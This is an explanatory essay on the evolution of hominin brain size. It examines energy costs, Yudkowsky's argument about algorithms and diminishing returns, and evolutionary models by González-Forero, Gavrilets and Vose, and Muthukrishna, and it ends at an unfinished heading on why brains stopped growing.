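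Comparisons between species fit fairly well with a weaker version of the claim, that brains grow more readily when thinking helps an animal get food. Among primates, bats and rodents, species that eat fruit or other animals have larger brains on average than those that eat leaves or grass. Evidence for social benefits is less consistent. Primates that live in larger groups tend to have larger brains, but this doesn't hold among the great apes. Heldstab and colleagues suggest that social skill often doesn't provide extra calories unless high rank gives an animal better access to food.

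Such comparisons can't easily separate causes from consequences. A better diet could allow a larger brain to evolve, or a larger brain could help an animal find better food. Species that are good at one kind of problem also tend to be good at others, so a brain that grew because it helped with foraging would probably improve social skills too. Researchers might then mistake the social skills for the reason it grew, a problem Heldstab and colleagues themselves warn about.

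Humans need only a small gain in foraging to fuel a larger brain. Suppose a forager gathers 500 kcal an hour for five hours, or 2,500 kcal a day. On the oxygen estimate given earlier, a brain 10% larger uses about 37 kcal more a day, so it covers its own energy use if it improves hourly returns by 1.5%. The entire growth of the hominin brain added about 220 kcal a day, which would have required an improvement of roughly 10%. The true figures are higher because adults also have to feed children, but even if they were several times higher, they would be small compared with the differences between human and ape foraging.

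Kraft and colleagues (2021), in *The energetics of uniquely human subsistence strategies*, measured some of those differences by comparing great apes with the Hadza, who hunt and gather, and the Tsimane of Bolivia, who farm, hunt and fish. The people used more energy each day to get food than the apes did, but they obtained far more calories per hour. For each calorie they used, they got back about as much as an ape does. Human methods of getting food therefore save time more than energy, which matters if feeding hours limit brain size.

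Much of this advantage depends on skills that take decades to learn. *A theory of human life history evolution* (Kaplan, Hill and colleagues, 2000) showed that young hunter-gatherers eat more than they produce until about age 20, and that hunters are most productive well into adulthood. Koster and colleagues (2020) examined about 23,000 hunting records from 40 places and put the average peak between ages 30 and 35. Physical strength usually peaks earlier, so experience probably explains much of the later improvement. Older hunters may also have better equipment, or work harder because they have more children to feed.

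This is good evidence that skill brings in energy, but it doesn't show how much of the skill depends on brain size. A hunter's brain doesn't grow between 20 and 35, so the improvement over those years comes from learning. He learns most of what he knows from others, including how to make a bow and read tracks, and a group can build up that knowledge over generations without any change in its members' brains. A larger brain may make it possible to learn so much, and the guppy experiments make a link between size and learning plausible. But the difference in hourly returns between a human and an ape combines the effects of brain size, tools, cooperation and knowledge passed down, so only part of it can count as a return on the extra brain tissue.

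The benefits of skill also come late, so the same improvement in foraging helps more where most children survive to adulthood. A population where many die young might gain nothing from larger brains that would be a net benefit elsewhere.

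## Does the growth of hominin brains show that returns exceeded costs?

Nobody can breed hominins for brain size or count the children they raised, so the main evidence that larger brains benefited them is that their brains grew. If selection for larger brains caused this growth, individuals with slightly larger brains must on average have left more descendants, which means that the net marginal return was positive. (This doesn't follow if the larger brain was only a by-product of selection on another trait.)

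The net advantage could still have been tiny. Hominin brains grew from about 500 to 1,350 cubic centimetres in roughly two million years, or 0.0012% per generation over 80,000 generations of 25 years each. In animal breeding, the change in a trait per generation equals its heritability multiplied by the difference between the average parent and the average individual. Suppose that hominin brains typically varied by 10% around the average, as ours do, and that genes accounted for half of this variation. Growth at this rate would then have required hominins with brains 10% larger than average to have only 0.024% more children than average, or about one extra child in 4,000.

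The benefit before costs must have been much larger than the net benefit. For a modern human, a brain 10% larger would have to make up for about 37 kcal a day that the body could use elsewhere. Hominin brains probably stayed close to their optimal size while that optimum slowly rose, so we need to know what raised it.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky thinks that better algorithms raised it. By algorithms he means the way the brain's circuits process information, as distinct from the amount of tissue. His argument has five steps:

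1. Selection tends to equalise the marginal fitness return on energy across the body.
2. During hominin evolution, algorithms improved, so brains could do more cognitive work with the same energy.
3. A more efficient brain can do its old work with less tissue, so hominin brains could have shrunk.
4. They grew instead, and used more energy in total.
5. Better algorithms must therefore have raised the marginal return on brain size, and neither the cognitive return nor the fitness return can have been diminishing strongly.

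The first step follows if, as Yudkowsky assumes, the body can use energy anywhere. If a little extra energy would raise fitness more in the immune system than in the brain, individuals whose bodies divert some energy from the brain to the immune system will leave more descendants. Each further unit diverted helps the immune system less and harms the brain more, because the brain loses its least useful activity first. The shift stops when the two marginal returns are equal.

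This is plausible as a rough rule. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that infectious disease killed a large share of people for most of history, and that people die of it more often during famines. Using energy for the brain could therefore easily lead to deaths. But a brain can't reduce its energy use in a famine without risking damage, so selection can move energy between organs over generations much more easily than an individual can from month to month.

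Selection also has to remove the harmful mutations that appear in each generation, and Shulman points out that it removes them faster from traits that matter more to fitness. If resistance to malaria affects survival more than slightly better hunting does, mutations that impair the brain will persist longer than those that weaken resistance. A brain may therefore perform worse than its energy supply allows, even if selection has divided the energy correctly.

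The second step is less secure. Yudkowsky argues that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is almost certainly in the algorithms. If enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain were enough to make it human, he says, evolution would have done so much sooner, because strong selection can change an organ's size quickly. The guppy experiments support his claim about speed. If each line accounted for half of the 15.4% difference after five generations, brain size changed by about 1.5% per generation, more than a thousand times as fast as in hominins.

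However, the slow growth of hominin brains doesn't show that it depended on better algorithms. It may have depended on better food, or on a way of life in which a larger brain was more useful. Yudkowsky also notes that human brains look much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, apart from a larger prefrontal cortex and probably many small changes to the circuits. He attributes this similarity to the time evolution needs to build complex new structures. If a mutation is useful only in combination with another, the other has to become common first. By his formula, a mutation that raises fitness by 3% takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. Only about 90 such mutations could have spread one after another in 80,000 generations, although many more could have spread at the same time.

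### When a better brain would shrink

Yudkowsky illustrates the third step with an imagined mutation that lets the brain do its usual work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. The animal could have a slightly smaller brain and use the saved 1% elsewhere, for example to fight infections. It could also put that energy back into the brain and think better, or even expand the brain beyond its original size.

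Yudkowsky describes two cases in which the brain would shrink. In one, the animal already thinks well enough for the life it leads, like his hunter who can outwit any deer. He compares this to someone whose rooms are already as bright as they want. If more efficient light bulbs become available, that person will keep the same amount of light and use less electricity.

In the other case, more thinking would still be useful, but one part of the brain is very hard to scale up. Yudkowsky's analogy is a meal that needs one hot dog and one bun. Each bun takes one unit of work, while the first hot dog takes one unit, the second takes two, and so on. Nine meals take 9 units for the buns and 45 for the hot dogs, or 54. Even if buns took no work, 54 units wouldn't be enough for ten meals, because ten hot dogs take 55. Similarly, making most of the brain more efficient may hardly help if the remaining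 part limits what the whole brain can do.

Because hominin brains grew, Yudkowsky concludes that neither case describes most of hominin evolution. He thinks there was a rebound effect, in which better algorithms made each gram of brain more useful and so made a larger brain worthwhile.

Human brains are about four times as large as chimpanzees' by Yudkowsky's figure, or three times according to *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates*, a 2018 review. Yudkowsky says the increase is very weak evidence of how much a larger brain could achieve with the same algorithms, because size and algorithms changed together. He is also unsure whether it puts an upper limit on the return to size, since difficult births may have kept heads from growing further. The cognitive return also can't be separated from the fitness return using fossils. In a LessWrong post introducing his paper, Yudkowsky describes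 the growth of hominin brains as evidence that the marginal fitness return on brain size increased, not as a direct measure of how intelligence scales with size.

### How quickly can returns diminish?

Yudkowsky says that returns were not "strongly" diminishing but doesn't say how strong that would have to be. A simple model, which is not his, can make this more precise. Let x be brain size and a the efficiency of the algorithms, so that the brain does ax units of cognitive work. Let b be the value of that work in the animal's environment and c the fitness cost of each unit of brain. Then:

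benefit = b × (ax)^(1−s) ÷ (1−s)

cost = c × x

The number s measures how quickly returns diminish. If brain size doubles, the marginal return falls to 71% of its previous value when s is 0.5, to half when s is 1 and to a quarter when s is 2. When s is 1, the benefit is b × ln(ax), the same kind of curve as in the earlier example. When s is above 1, the total benefit has an upper limit, just as a hunter can't do better than outwit every deer.

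At the optimal size, the marginal return equals the marginal cost:

b × a^(1−s) × x^(−s) = c

Solving for x gives:

x = (b/c)^(1/s) × a^(1/s − 1)

Better algorithms have two opposite effects on the optimal brain size. Each unit of brain does more work, which makes adding another unit more useful, but the existing brain also does more work, which makes additional work less valuable. The first effect is stronger when s is below 1, so the optimal size increases, while above 1 the second is stronger and it decreases. A 10% gain in efficiency makes the optimal brain 10% larger if s is 0.5 and about 5% smaller if s is 2.

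In Yudkowsky's example, efficiency rises by a factor of 20/19, or about 5.3%. If the value of energy elsewhere in the body stays the same, the results are:

| s | Brain's share of the body's energy | Change in cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21.1% | +10.8% |
| 1 | 20.0% | +5.3% |
| 2 | 19.5% | +2.6% |
| Extremely high | 19.0% | almost none |

The brain's share falls to 19% only if extra thinking has almost no benefit. In the other cases, the animal thinks better than before, even if its brain has shrunk.

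Hominin brains could thus have grown even though each added gram brought less benefit than the one before. Better algorithms alone could have caused some growth if s was below 1, but s has to be well below 1 for them to explain a threefold increase. At 0.5, efficiency would have to triple, while at 0.8 it would have to rise 81-fold. At 1 or above, no improvement in algorithms would be enough.

A larger brain can also make further algorithmic improvements more valuable. Yudkowsky gives the example of an innovation that costs a million dollars and improves everything a company does by 1%. It would be a bad investment for a company worth $10 million but a great one for a company worth $1 billion. In the model, if s is 0.5, tripling the size of the brain makes a 1% gain in efficiency 73% more valuable. Mutations that improve the algorithms would then spread more easily and favour an even larger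 brain. This feedback could help explain why brains kept growing for about two million years, which a one-off change could not explain. But it also depends on s being below 1. At 1, a larger brain doesn't change the value of better algorithms, and above 1 it reduces their value.

### Other causes of a larger brain

The optimal size depends on b and c as well as on the algorithms. Anything that makes brain tissue less costly or thinking more valuable will enlarge the brain, however quickly returns diminish:

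| s | 10% better algorithms | c halves, or b doubles | Rise in b/c needed to triple brain size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% larger | 4 times as large | 1.7-fold |
| 0.8 | 2.4% larger | 2.4 times as large | 2.4-fold |
| 1 | no change | 2 times as large | 3-fold |
| 2 | 5% smaller | 1.4 times as large | 9-fold |

The argument has a serious identification problem, economists' term for when several different causes could have produced the same data. A threefold increase in brain size could have come from much better algorithms and slowly diminishing returns, or from unchanged algorithms and a richer diet. If s was 0.5, a 42% fall in the cost of brain tissue would have been enough by itself to produce that increase.

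There is good reason to think that costs matter. In *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025) argue, as Heldstab and colleagues do, that benefits alone can't explain the differences between species, since brains have grown over evolutionary time in some classes of vertebrates and not in others. Costs can also fall without a richer diet or a smaller gut. *The Expensive-Tissue Hypothesis in Vertebrates* mentions a steadier food supply as another way for larger brains to evolve. If famines made a large brain so costly, a hominin who could dig up roots in a bad season might have supported a larger brain on the same average diet.

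The value of thinking probably rose too. Shulman argues that language and technology greatly increased the return on a large brain, because a child could learn useful skills from others instead of discovering them alone. Other primates sometimes invent a technique and copy it from one another, but they rarely teach it and easily lose it. He thinks hominins began to gain techniques faster than they lost them, and that this made intelligence more valuable. Whales have very large brains but no hands, so they have fewer ways to benefit from intelligence.

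The AI researcher Paul Christiano makes a similar point in a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He argues that chimpanzees are not mainly selected for making technology or passing on culture, so he wouldn't be surprised if simple changes could make them much better at both. He adds that when a species or its environment changes, the fitness return on a particular skill can change very quickly. If he is right, b could have risen suddenly in hominins while the brain's basic algorithms stayed much the same.

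Lower mortality would also have increased the benefits of a larger brain. Econlib (2005) quotes the economist Arthur Robson, who argued that hunter-gatherers could never recoup their investment in children if they died at the rate chimpanzees do. The post compares this to a firm giving away free samples, which makes sense only if the firm expects to stay in business long enough to earn back the cost. Shulman gives a more extreme example of an animal with a 50% chance of dying every few months. If the period is three months, only one in 1,024 would survive a 30-month childhood.

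Even a modest change in mortality could have had a large effect on brain size. Suppose the benefits of a larger brain begin at age 20. If 4% of young hominins die each year, 44% live long enough to benefit, but if only 2% die each year, 67% do. This raises b by about half. With costs unchanged and s at 0.5, the best brain becomes 2.3 times as large. However, lower mortality may have been partly a result of larger brains as well as a cause.

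Better algorithms, easier access to energy and more valuable thinking could all have contributed to brain growth, and may have reinforced one another. *Homo floresiensis* made sophisticated tools with a brain no larger than an ape's, which hints that algorithms improved. Its tools may also owe a lot to culture, or to hands better suited to making them. But if its algorithms were better than an ape's, then better algorithms don't always lead to a larger brain.

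We can't calculate s from the growth of the brain because we don't know how much b and c changed, but the growth makes it unlikely that returns diminished very sharply between an ape-sized and a human-sized brain. If the value of thinking doubled and the cost of brain tissue halved, b/c would have risen fourfold, and with unchanged algorithms the brain could have tripled in size only if s was no higher than about 1.3. With an s of 5, the same growth would have required a 243-fold rise in b/c. However, s could still have been slightly above 1, in which case better algorithms alone would have made brains smaller.

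### The pace of growth

Yudkowsky also thinks a graph of hominin brain size over time looks straight or curves slightly upward. He argues that progress should have slowed if improvements in cognition had become much harder to find as brains got better. He admits that stronger selection on intelligence could have hidden such a slowdown. Once hominins competed mainly by using their brains, differences in intelligence would have affected fitness more than before.

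He thinks stronger selection can't explain everything, because mutations with small advantages rarely spread. By his formula, a mutation that raises fitness by 3% has a 6% chance of spreading through the population. If the advantage were only 0.3%, the chance would be 0.6%, and spreading would take ten times as long. If each new improvement in the brain had raised fitness much less than the last, evolution would soon have become very slow.

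This is a reasonable argument about fitness, but it is weaker evidence about cognition. Yudkowsky gives an exception. If hominins preferred to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, someone only slightly cleverer than their rivals could have had many more children. Improvements in thinking could then have kept spreading even if they were getting smaller.

A steady increase in brain size is also weak evidence of steady progress in algorithms. In the model above, with s at 0.8, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms enlarges the brain by only 19%, so the best algorithms might have appeared early or late without much effect on skull size.

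Yudkowsky adds that if progress became much harder, other species should have had time to catch up with hominins. Many species are poisonous, for instance, and none is so far ahead that it dominates the rest. But chimpanzees may have fallen behind because they had less to gain from intelligence. They had no language for sharing what they learned, and selection on them favoured other abilities. The gap between chimpanzees and hominins therefore doesn't show how hard it was to improve a brain.

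### Is the argument circular?

Yudkowsky suggested that if brains recently stopped growing or began to shrink, the fitness return on cognition or the cognitive return on brain size may have levelled off. In an online discussion of his paper, one commenter called this reasoning circular because we have no measure of fitness for these populations, so the conclusion follows only if we define fitness by brain size.

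The charge is too strong. Fitness means expected reproductive success, regardless of brain size. Yudkowsky treats brain size as an effect of selection and infers from it what selection probably favoured, much as an economist might infer from higher sales that demand has risen. Researchers can also measure the benefits of a larger brain separately in living animals. *A larger brain confers a benefit* reports a maze experiment that would have counted against a cognitive benefit if large-brained male guppies had learned no faster than small-brained ones.

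But the commenter is right that this explanation can fit any change in brain size. If hominin brains grow, we can say that the return on size rose, and if they shrink, we can say that it fell. That tells us little unless we have separate evidence about what changed. Economists have the same problem with sales figures, because people may buy more of something when they want it more or when it becomes cheaper. Knowing the price helps economists distinguish between the two.

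Hominins left some evidence besides the growth of their brains. Stone tools and cut marks on animal bones can show whether food became easier to get, and skeletons give a rough idea of how long hominins lived. Evidence about the brain's algorithms is much harder to find, since a skull preserves the brain's size and outer shape but not its circuits.

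## Under what conditions do evolutionary models produce a human-sized brain?

Researchers use mathematical models to study why hominin brains grew, because skulls alone can't show the cause. In a model, they can change one condition, hold the others fixed and calculate what size of brain evolves. Most of these models show only whether brains grow or shrink. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) used a model that includes measurements of the energy that tissue requires, so it can predict brain and body sizes in kilograms. They calculated the sizes at which brains and bodies would stop evolving. In 2024, González-Forero extended the model to follow brain size as it evolves.

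### Energy, tissue and skills

The model covers only females, who reproduce without mating. Each has three kinds of tissue: brain, reproductive tissue (ovarian follicles about to release an egg) and everything else. Follicles use about nine times as much energy per kilogram as the brain. A female's energy budget depends on her body size and how efficiently she gets food. For each tenth of a year of her life, her genes determine how she divides the energy available for growth among the three tissues.

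The brain devotes half of its energy to skills for getting food. González-Forero measures these skills in terabytes. Learning one terabyte uses 250 megajoules (MJ), and remembering it uses 50 MJ a year. The terabytes shouldn't be taken literally, because they depend on a rough estimate of what memory costs. For a fully grown brain, these assumptions give:

skill gained per year = (energy for skills − 50 × current skill) ÷ 250

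A 1.3-kilogram brain uses about 407 MJ a year, of which about 203 MJ is available for skills. Learning stops when memory uses all of this energy, at about 4 terabytes, compared with 1.9 terabytes for a 0.6-kilogram brain. The benefits of a large brain come late in the model too, because even a child born with a full-sized brain would need 3.5 years to learn half of what she could eventually know and 11.5 years to learn 90%.

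More skill raises the energy budget, as better foraging does in living hunter-gatherers. How much it helps depends on the kinds of challenge a female faces when she looks for food:

- Ecological: she works alone, for example to dig up a root.
- Cooperative: she and another female of the same age work together.
- Competitive between individuals: she tries to outsmart another female.
- Competitive between groups: she and a partner try to outsmart another pair.

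### Strongly and weakly diminishing returns to learning

In the model, human-sized brains and bodies evolve if ecological challenges are common and moderately hard, and if the returns to learning diminish only weakly. When returns diminish weakly, a forager who is already skilled can still get much more food by learning more.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the first terabyte of skill raises a forager's efficiency by 20 percentage points. If each further terabyte adds half as much as the one before, her efficiency is 30% with 2 terabytes and 37.5% with 4. If each adds 90% as much, the figures are 38% and 69%. For a body of the same size, doubling her skill from 2 to 4 terabytes increases her energy budget by a quarter in the first case and by four-fifths in the second. Only the larger increase is likely to supply enough energy for a brain twice as large.

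González-Forero and Gardner suggest that shared culture can keep the returns on skill from falling quickly. If a group has accumulated a lot of knowledge, even a skilled adult has useful things to learn from others. But their model doesn't include culture, only a curve relating skill to energy intake. Anything else that produced the same curve, such as a wider choice of foods that take skill to get, would have the same effect.

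Like Yudkowsky's argument, this result suggests that returns didn't diminish sharply as hominin brains grew. But it concerns only the value of skill. In the model, adult skill is proportional to brain size, so each extra gram of brain adds the same amount of skill. If each extra gram of real brain tissue added less and less skill, skill would have had to be more valuable to support a brain of the same size. The model therefore can't show how much a larger brain improves thinking.

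### Competition and cooperation

When females compete with each other for food, each gains by being slightly cleverer than her rivals, which can start an arms race in brain size. But if all their brains grow equally, nobody wins more often than before, and they all have to fuel a larger brain. González-Forero and Gardner found that such arms races did not lead to stable human-sized brains and bodies once they accounted for the energy that brains use.

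In the model, cooperation made brains smaller because a female who could rely on a partner's skill needed less of her own and could save energy by growing a smaller brain. In the news report *How human brains became so big* (2018), González-Forero summed up the results by saying that "social demands fail to lead to human sized brains".

This could be consistent with Burkart and colleagues' argument that large brains required help from others, although the two seem to conflict. Burkart and colleagues were writing about adults who feed or look after the young, while the model's cooperation is between foragers of the same age. In the model, human-sized brains also evolve only if mothers give their young a lot of help. Help in childhood can supply the energy to grow a larger brain, even though a partner's skill in adulthood makes one less necessary.

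Ancestral body size also matters. With the mix of challenges that best fits *Homo sapiens*, brains evolved to human size only if the ancestral females had genes for a large body. Otherwise, the brain could disappear over the course of evolution. When females faced only ecological challenges, brains grew even if the ancestors were small-bodied.

### How well does the model fit hominins?

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve*, compared the model's results with fossils and living people. González-Forero built the model, so this was not an independent test, but the paper reports the model's failures as well as its successes.

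The model closely matches the adult brain and body sizes of six *Homo* species, but this is weak evidence for the model because the researchers chose the mix of challenges that best reproduced each species' sizes. To match two numbers per species, they could vary three proportions (the fourth follows from the others) and choose the learning curve. The best mix for *H. sapiens* was 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperative ones and 10% competition between groups. For Neanderthals it was 80% ecological and 20% cooperative. We can't check these figures because there is hardly any evidence about how hominins divided their time.

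The age at which the brain reaches its adult size is a better test, because the researchers didn't choose the mix of challenges to match it:

| Species | Returns to learning | Predicted age at adult brain size |
|---|---|---|
| *H. habilis* | Strongly diminishing | 2–3 years |
| *H. ergaster* | Strongly diminishing | 3–4 years |
| *H. erectus* | Strongly diminishing | 7–8 years |
| *H. heidelbergensis* | Weakly diminishing | About 11 years |
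| Neanderthals | Weakly diminishing | Over 12 years |
| *H. sapiens* | Weakly diminishing | Over 12 years |

Brain scans suggest that total brain volume in living people peaks at about age 12, close to the prediction. Older studies found that the brain reaches 90 to 100% of its adult size by the age of five to seven, so the comparison depends partly on how much weight we give to the last few per cent of growth. The test is also not fully independent, because the researchers adjusted the cost of learning, the amount of maternal care and the returns to learning until growth in the model roughly matched that of real people. The order of the other species is plausible, but little fossil evidence shows how their brains grew.

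The switch to weakly diminishing returns comes between *H. erectus* and *H. heidelbergensis*. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out that this fits the archaeology, since complex stone tools suggest that hominins began to build on earlier generations' knowledge at about that time. But strongly diminishing returns were enough to produce the *H. erectus* brain of about 1,000 grams. If the model is right, building on earlier generations' knowledge was needed mainly for the later increase in brain size.

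The model is less accurate about how brains reached their final sizes. The simulated *H. habilis* brain swings between 400 and almost 1,000 grams before it settles, probably because the researchers changed the conditions all at once. *H. heidelbergensis* reaches its full brain size in about 1.1 million years, starting from brains like those of *H. habilis*. If that growth began with the genus *Homo* about 2.8 million years ago, it would have finished a million years too early. However, the researchers assumed rather than measured how many years each step represents.

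So far, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles have compared only one version of the model with the evidence, without a formal statistical test. A proper comparison would need hundreds of thousands of runs. That was impractical when each run took about three days, but a run now takes about four minutes.

### Is the brain a by-product of fertility?

In the 2024 version, the brain grows from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms even though selection never acts on it directly. A female's fertility is proportional to the mass of her follicles, and her chance of surviving from one age to the next never changes. Only the follicles affect fitness directly. The brain grows because it is genetically correlated with follicles later in life, which means that mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase the number of follicles a female has as an adult. In simplified form:

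change in brain size = m × (C₁S₁ + C₂S₂ + …)

Here m depends on the supply of mutations, C is the genetic covariance between brain size and follicles at a given age, and S is the strength of selection on follicles at that age. Selection favours more follicles at every age, but more strongly in the young. The covariance is negative at early ages and positive later. Suppose there were only two ages, with C = −1 and S = 3 at the first, and C = 3 and S = 2 at the second. The products of C and S would sum to −3 + 6 = 3, so larger brains would evolve. If every C were zero, brain size wouldn't change.

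González-Forero and Gómez-Robles conclude that the human brain is a by-product in this model. If brains grew as a by-product, their growth doesn't seem to show that larger brains had a net benefit.

But in this model, brain size is tied to fertility because brains are useful. During development, a larger brain learns more skills, which bring in more energy, which can support more follicles. The correlation comes from this process, not from mutations built to change the growth of both brain and follicles. If that made the brain a by-product, then any organ that helps an animal only by getting it food, such as the gut, would be one too.

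In González-Forero's equations, a mutation that directs more energy to brain growth spreads only if its total effect on fitness, through every tissue and at every later age, is positive. He found that at the start of the simulation this effect was positive early in life, and that it fell towards zero as brains evolved towards their final size. This is what we would expect if the net marginal return on brain growth was positive at first and brains then approached their optimum.

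The result weakens the stronger inference that every increase in brain size raised fitness. By the end of the simulation, slightly smaller brains would have raised fitness slightly, but they didn't evolve because genes in the model control how a female divides her energy, not the size of her brain, and no available change in that division would have raised fitness. González-Forero suggests that selection may have turned against larger brains early in life because he gave all newborns the same brain size and didn't let it evolve. This part of the result may therefore be weak evidence about real hominins.

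### What the assumptions leave out

The model produces no direct selection on the brain because of its assumptions about fertility and survival, as González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge. Skill would directly affect a female's survival if it helped her escape a predator or get through a famine, and the guppy experiments suggest that larger brains can have such benefits. The model shows that brains could have grown without these benefits, but it doesn't show that they did.

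Assuming constant survival also leaves out some of the drawbacks of a large brain. In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, a commentary on the 2018 results, McElreath (2018) notes that human children prioritize brain growth, which keeps their bodies small and vulnerable for longer. In the model, small children are no more likely to die than large ones, and difficult births cause no deaths.

The number of children a woman raises depends on whether she can feed them and how soon she can have the next, as well as on her follicles. A larger brain could help with both feeding and timing in ways unrelated to her follicles. Treating fertility as dependent only on follicles is therefore a simplification, though it is convenient and doctors do use follicle counts as a sign of fertility.

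In the model, the brain's energy use affects fitness only through development, by leaving less energy for other tissues. It usually still reduces fitness, but at the very start of the simulation, slightly higher energy use per gram of brain would have increased it. This may be because the energy for skills is a fixed share of the energy the brain uses. By the formula above, doubling the energy use of each gram would double adult skill. A brain that used less energy per gram, as human neurons may do, would support less skill unless learning or memory also took less energy. The model therefore isn't well suited to testing the idea that more efficient brains grew larger.

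González-Forero and Gómez-Robles also cite genetic evidence for a link between brains and fertility, such as the finding that many genes active in the brain are also active in the testes. But this suggests that single genes affect both organs, whereas the model's correlation arises from how a female gets and uses energy. The genetic findings therefore aren't good evidence for the model's explanation.

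In 2016, an analysis by Grabowski concluded that selection on brain size itself must have driven the evolution of larger brains. González-Forero notes that this analysis assumed selection on other traits didn't matter, but in his own model, selection can act directly only on follicles. Both results largely depend on which traits the researcher allowed selection to act on, so neither settles whether hominins with better brains were more likely to survive.

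### Competition for mates

In *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, Gavrilets and Vose (2006) found that social competition could lead to large brains. In their simulation, males compete for mates using learned strategies, such as deception or forming alliances. Genes control how easily a male learns and how many strategies his brain can hold, up to a maximum that the researchers set. Males invent strategies and learn them from one another, and those who know more good ones win more contests.

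In the model, learning ability and storage capacity barely change for several thousand generations. Neither is useful without the other, and a male also needs other males who know something worth learning. Once these conditions are all met, learning ability and capacity rise quickly for 5,000 to 10,000 generations, until the brain reaches the maximum capacity or its costs prevent further growth.

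The results depend heavily on how little a large brain costs. A child's chance of surviving to adulthood is:

exp(−(a² + (c ÷ maximum c)²) ÷ 8)

In Gavrilets and Vose's model, an individual with the highest possible learning ability and capacity still has a 78% chance of surviving. In one set of runs, learning ability averaged 0.33 and capacity 54.5 out of a possible 64, which gives a survival rate of about 90%. A male who wins every contest has ten times the mating chances of one who wins half. With such a large mating reward and such a small survival penalty, it isn't surprising that capacity grew almost to its limit. When Gavrilets and Vose halved the reward, capacity fell only to 47.5.

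González-Forero and Gardner's result doesn't refute Gavrilets and Vose's. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, females compete for food, not mates, so the winner gets more energy but no direct reproductive advantage. Competition for mates can favour a larger brain even if that brain brings in no extra energy. But Gavrilets and Vose didn't base the cost of a brain on its energy use, so their model can't predict a brain size in kilograms. It only shows that an arms race over mates could have enlarged brains if the costs were low enough.

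Such an arms race may also have been too fast to explain the whole increase in hominin brain size, which took about two million years. Gavrilets and Vose estimate that it would last 10,000 to 20,000 generations, or 250,000 to 500,000 years with generations of 25 years. Competition for mates could more easily explain a short burst of growth.

As brains grew, they held more strategies, but the strategies became simpler. Although complex strategies helped males more, simple ones were easier to learn, and they spread faster.

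### Learning from others

In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated culture, which González-Forero and Gardner had left out. The simulated animals live in 50 groups and can learn by trial and error or from others. Brain size limits how much an animal can know. For an animal with no knowledge, the risk of death rises with the square of brain size, from 25% at a size of 50 in the model's units to 100% at a size of 100. Knowledge lowers this risk and helps an animal have more offspring.

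An animal that learns only by copying its parent gains nothing from a larger brain than its parent's until some animal discovers new knowledge for it to store. Once a group knows enough, animals that learn well from others do better, and more knowledge also allows the group to grow. A larger group makes more discoveries, which makes larger brains more useful. This feedback can lead to rapid brain growth like that of hominins, but only under narrow conditions. Animals have to copy accurately and be able to choose among many others to learn from.

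In Muthukrishna and colleagues' model, reproduction can't be too unequal either. If the most knowledgeable males father most of the young, brains grow quickly at first, but the group loses the variety it needs to learn new things and is more likely to die out. But in Gavrilets and Vose's model, brains grow larger when winning males have a greater reproductive advantage. The results differ because Gavrilets and Vose reward males for beating one another, while Muthukrishna and colleagues reward knowledge that can also support a larger group.

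Their results also show that social life can have opposite effects on brain size. A partner who finds food for you reduces your need for a large brain, while one who teaches you to find it gives you more to learn. Hominins probably did both, and the effect on their brains would have depended on how much they did of each.

### Large brains without culture

The same model predicts that animals can evolve larger brains without learning much from others if they live where learned skills give access to plenty of food. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (Basava, Bendixen and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. Many of these animals live alone, die after breeding once and sometimes eat one another, so they have little chance to learn from their parents or neighbours.

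The researchers collected data on all 79 species with suitable brain measurements and accounted for body size and how closely the species were related. Species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains than open-water species, by 0.58 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale (95% interval 0.08 to 1.07). Species whose range began at greater depths had smaller brains. Species that live in groups had slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, but the interval ran from −0.60 to 0.17, so there may be no difference.

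This result fits the prediction but is a weak test of it. The model allows sociality to have a small effect, no effect or a negative one, so only a clear positive effect would have counted against it. Other theories also predict larger brains in rich or complex habitats. Basava and colleagues point out that larger brains may have come first and allowed some species to move to the seafloor. Muthukrishna was one of the researchers, although they registered their predictions in advance.

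The study also doesn't test whether culture can produce a human-sized brain, since it covers only the route without culture. Nor can it separate the effect of rich food from that of difficult foraging. Muthukrishna's model favours larger brains where a little knowledge brings in a lot of food, whereas González-Forero's requires foraging to be fairly hard. The seafloor tends to have both more food and more varied prey than open water, so the larger brains of species living there fit either model.

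### Stable and changing environments

One popular idea is that larger brains evolved because they helped animals cope with changing environments. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles suggest that Eurasia's strong seasons could have made ecological challenges more common for Neanderthals, and so favoured larger brains. In *Big Brains and Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2026) tested the general idea with simulated foragers controlled by small neural networks.

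Each forager moved around a grid of 100 squares with ten edible and ten poisonous items, which it could tell apart by colour. It learned during its life from the results of eating them. A network of the starting size used as much energy in 100 steps as one edible item provided, and a network twice as large used twice as much. In changing environments, the colours of the foods varied with the seasons. Some populations faced four seasons from the beginning, while others first evolved in an unchanging environment and then moved to four seasons, either suddenly or gradually. The researchers ran each version 20 times, for 1,100 generations.

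Changing environments did not favour larger networks. Networks shrank in populations that faced changing environments from the start. They also shrank in populations that began in a stable environment and later faced change, but usually remained larger than in the first group. The populations that began in a stable environment also collected more food than the first group when the seasonal colours were unpredictable, but not when they were predictable.

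Heesom-Green and colleagues conclude that large brains may evolve where energy is easy to get and later help animals live in less stable places. They cite a study of birds that found larger brains usually evolved before a move into more variable habitats. In hominins, too, a link between large brains and a variable climate wouldn't show that the climate caused brains to grow.

However, the networks barely grew under stable conditions. The correlation between network size and generation was 0.037, so the later difference seems to have come mainly from less shrinkage. The populations with a stable start also had up to 200 generations to evolve in an easier environment, which could have improved their foraging regardless of network size. To find out whether size helped, the researchers would need to compare large and small networks with the same history.

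## Why did human brains stop growing?

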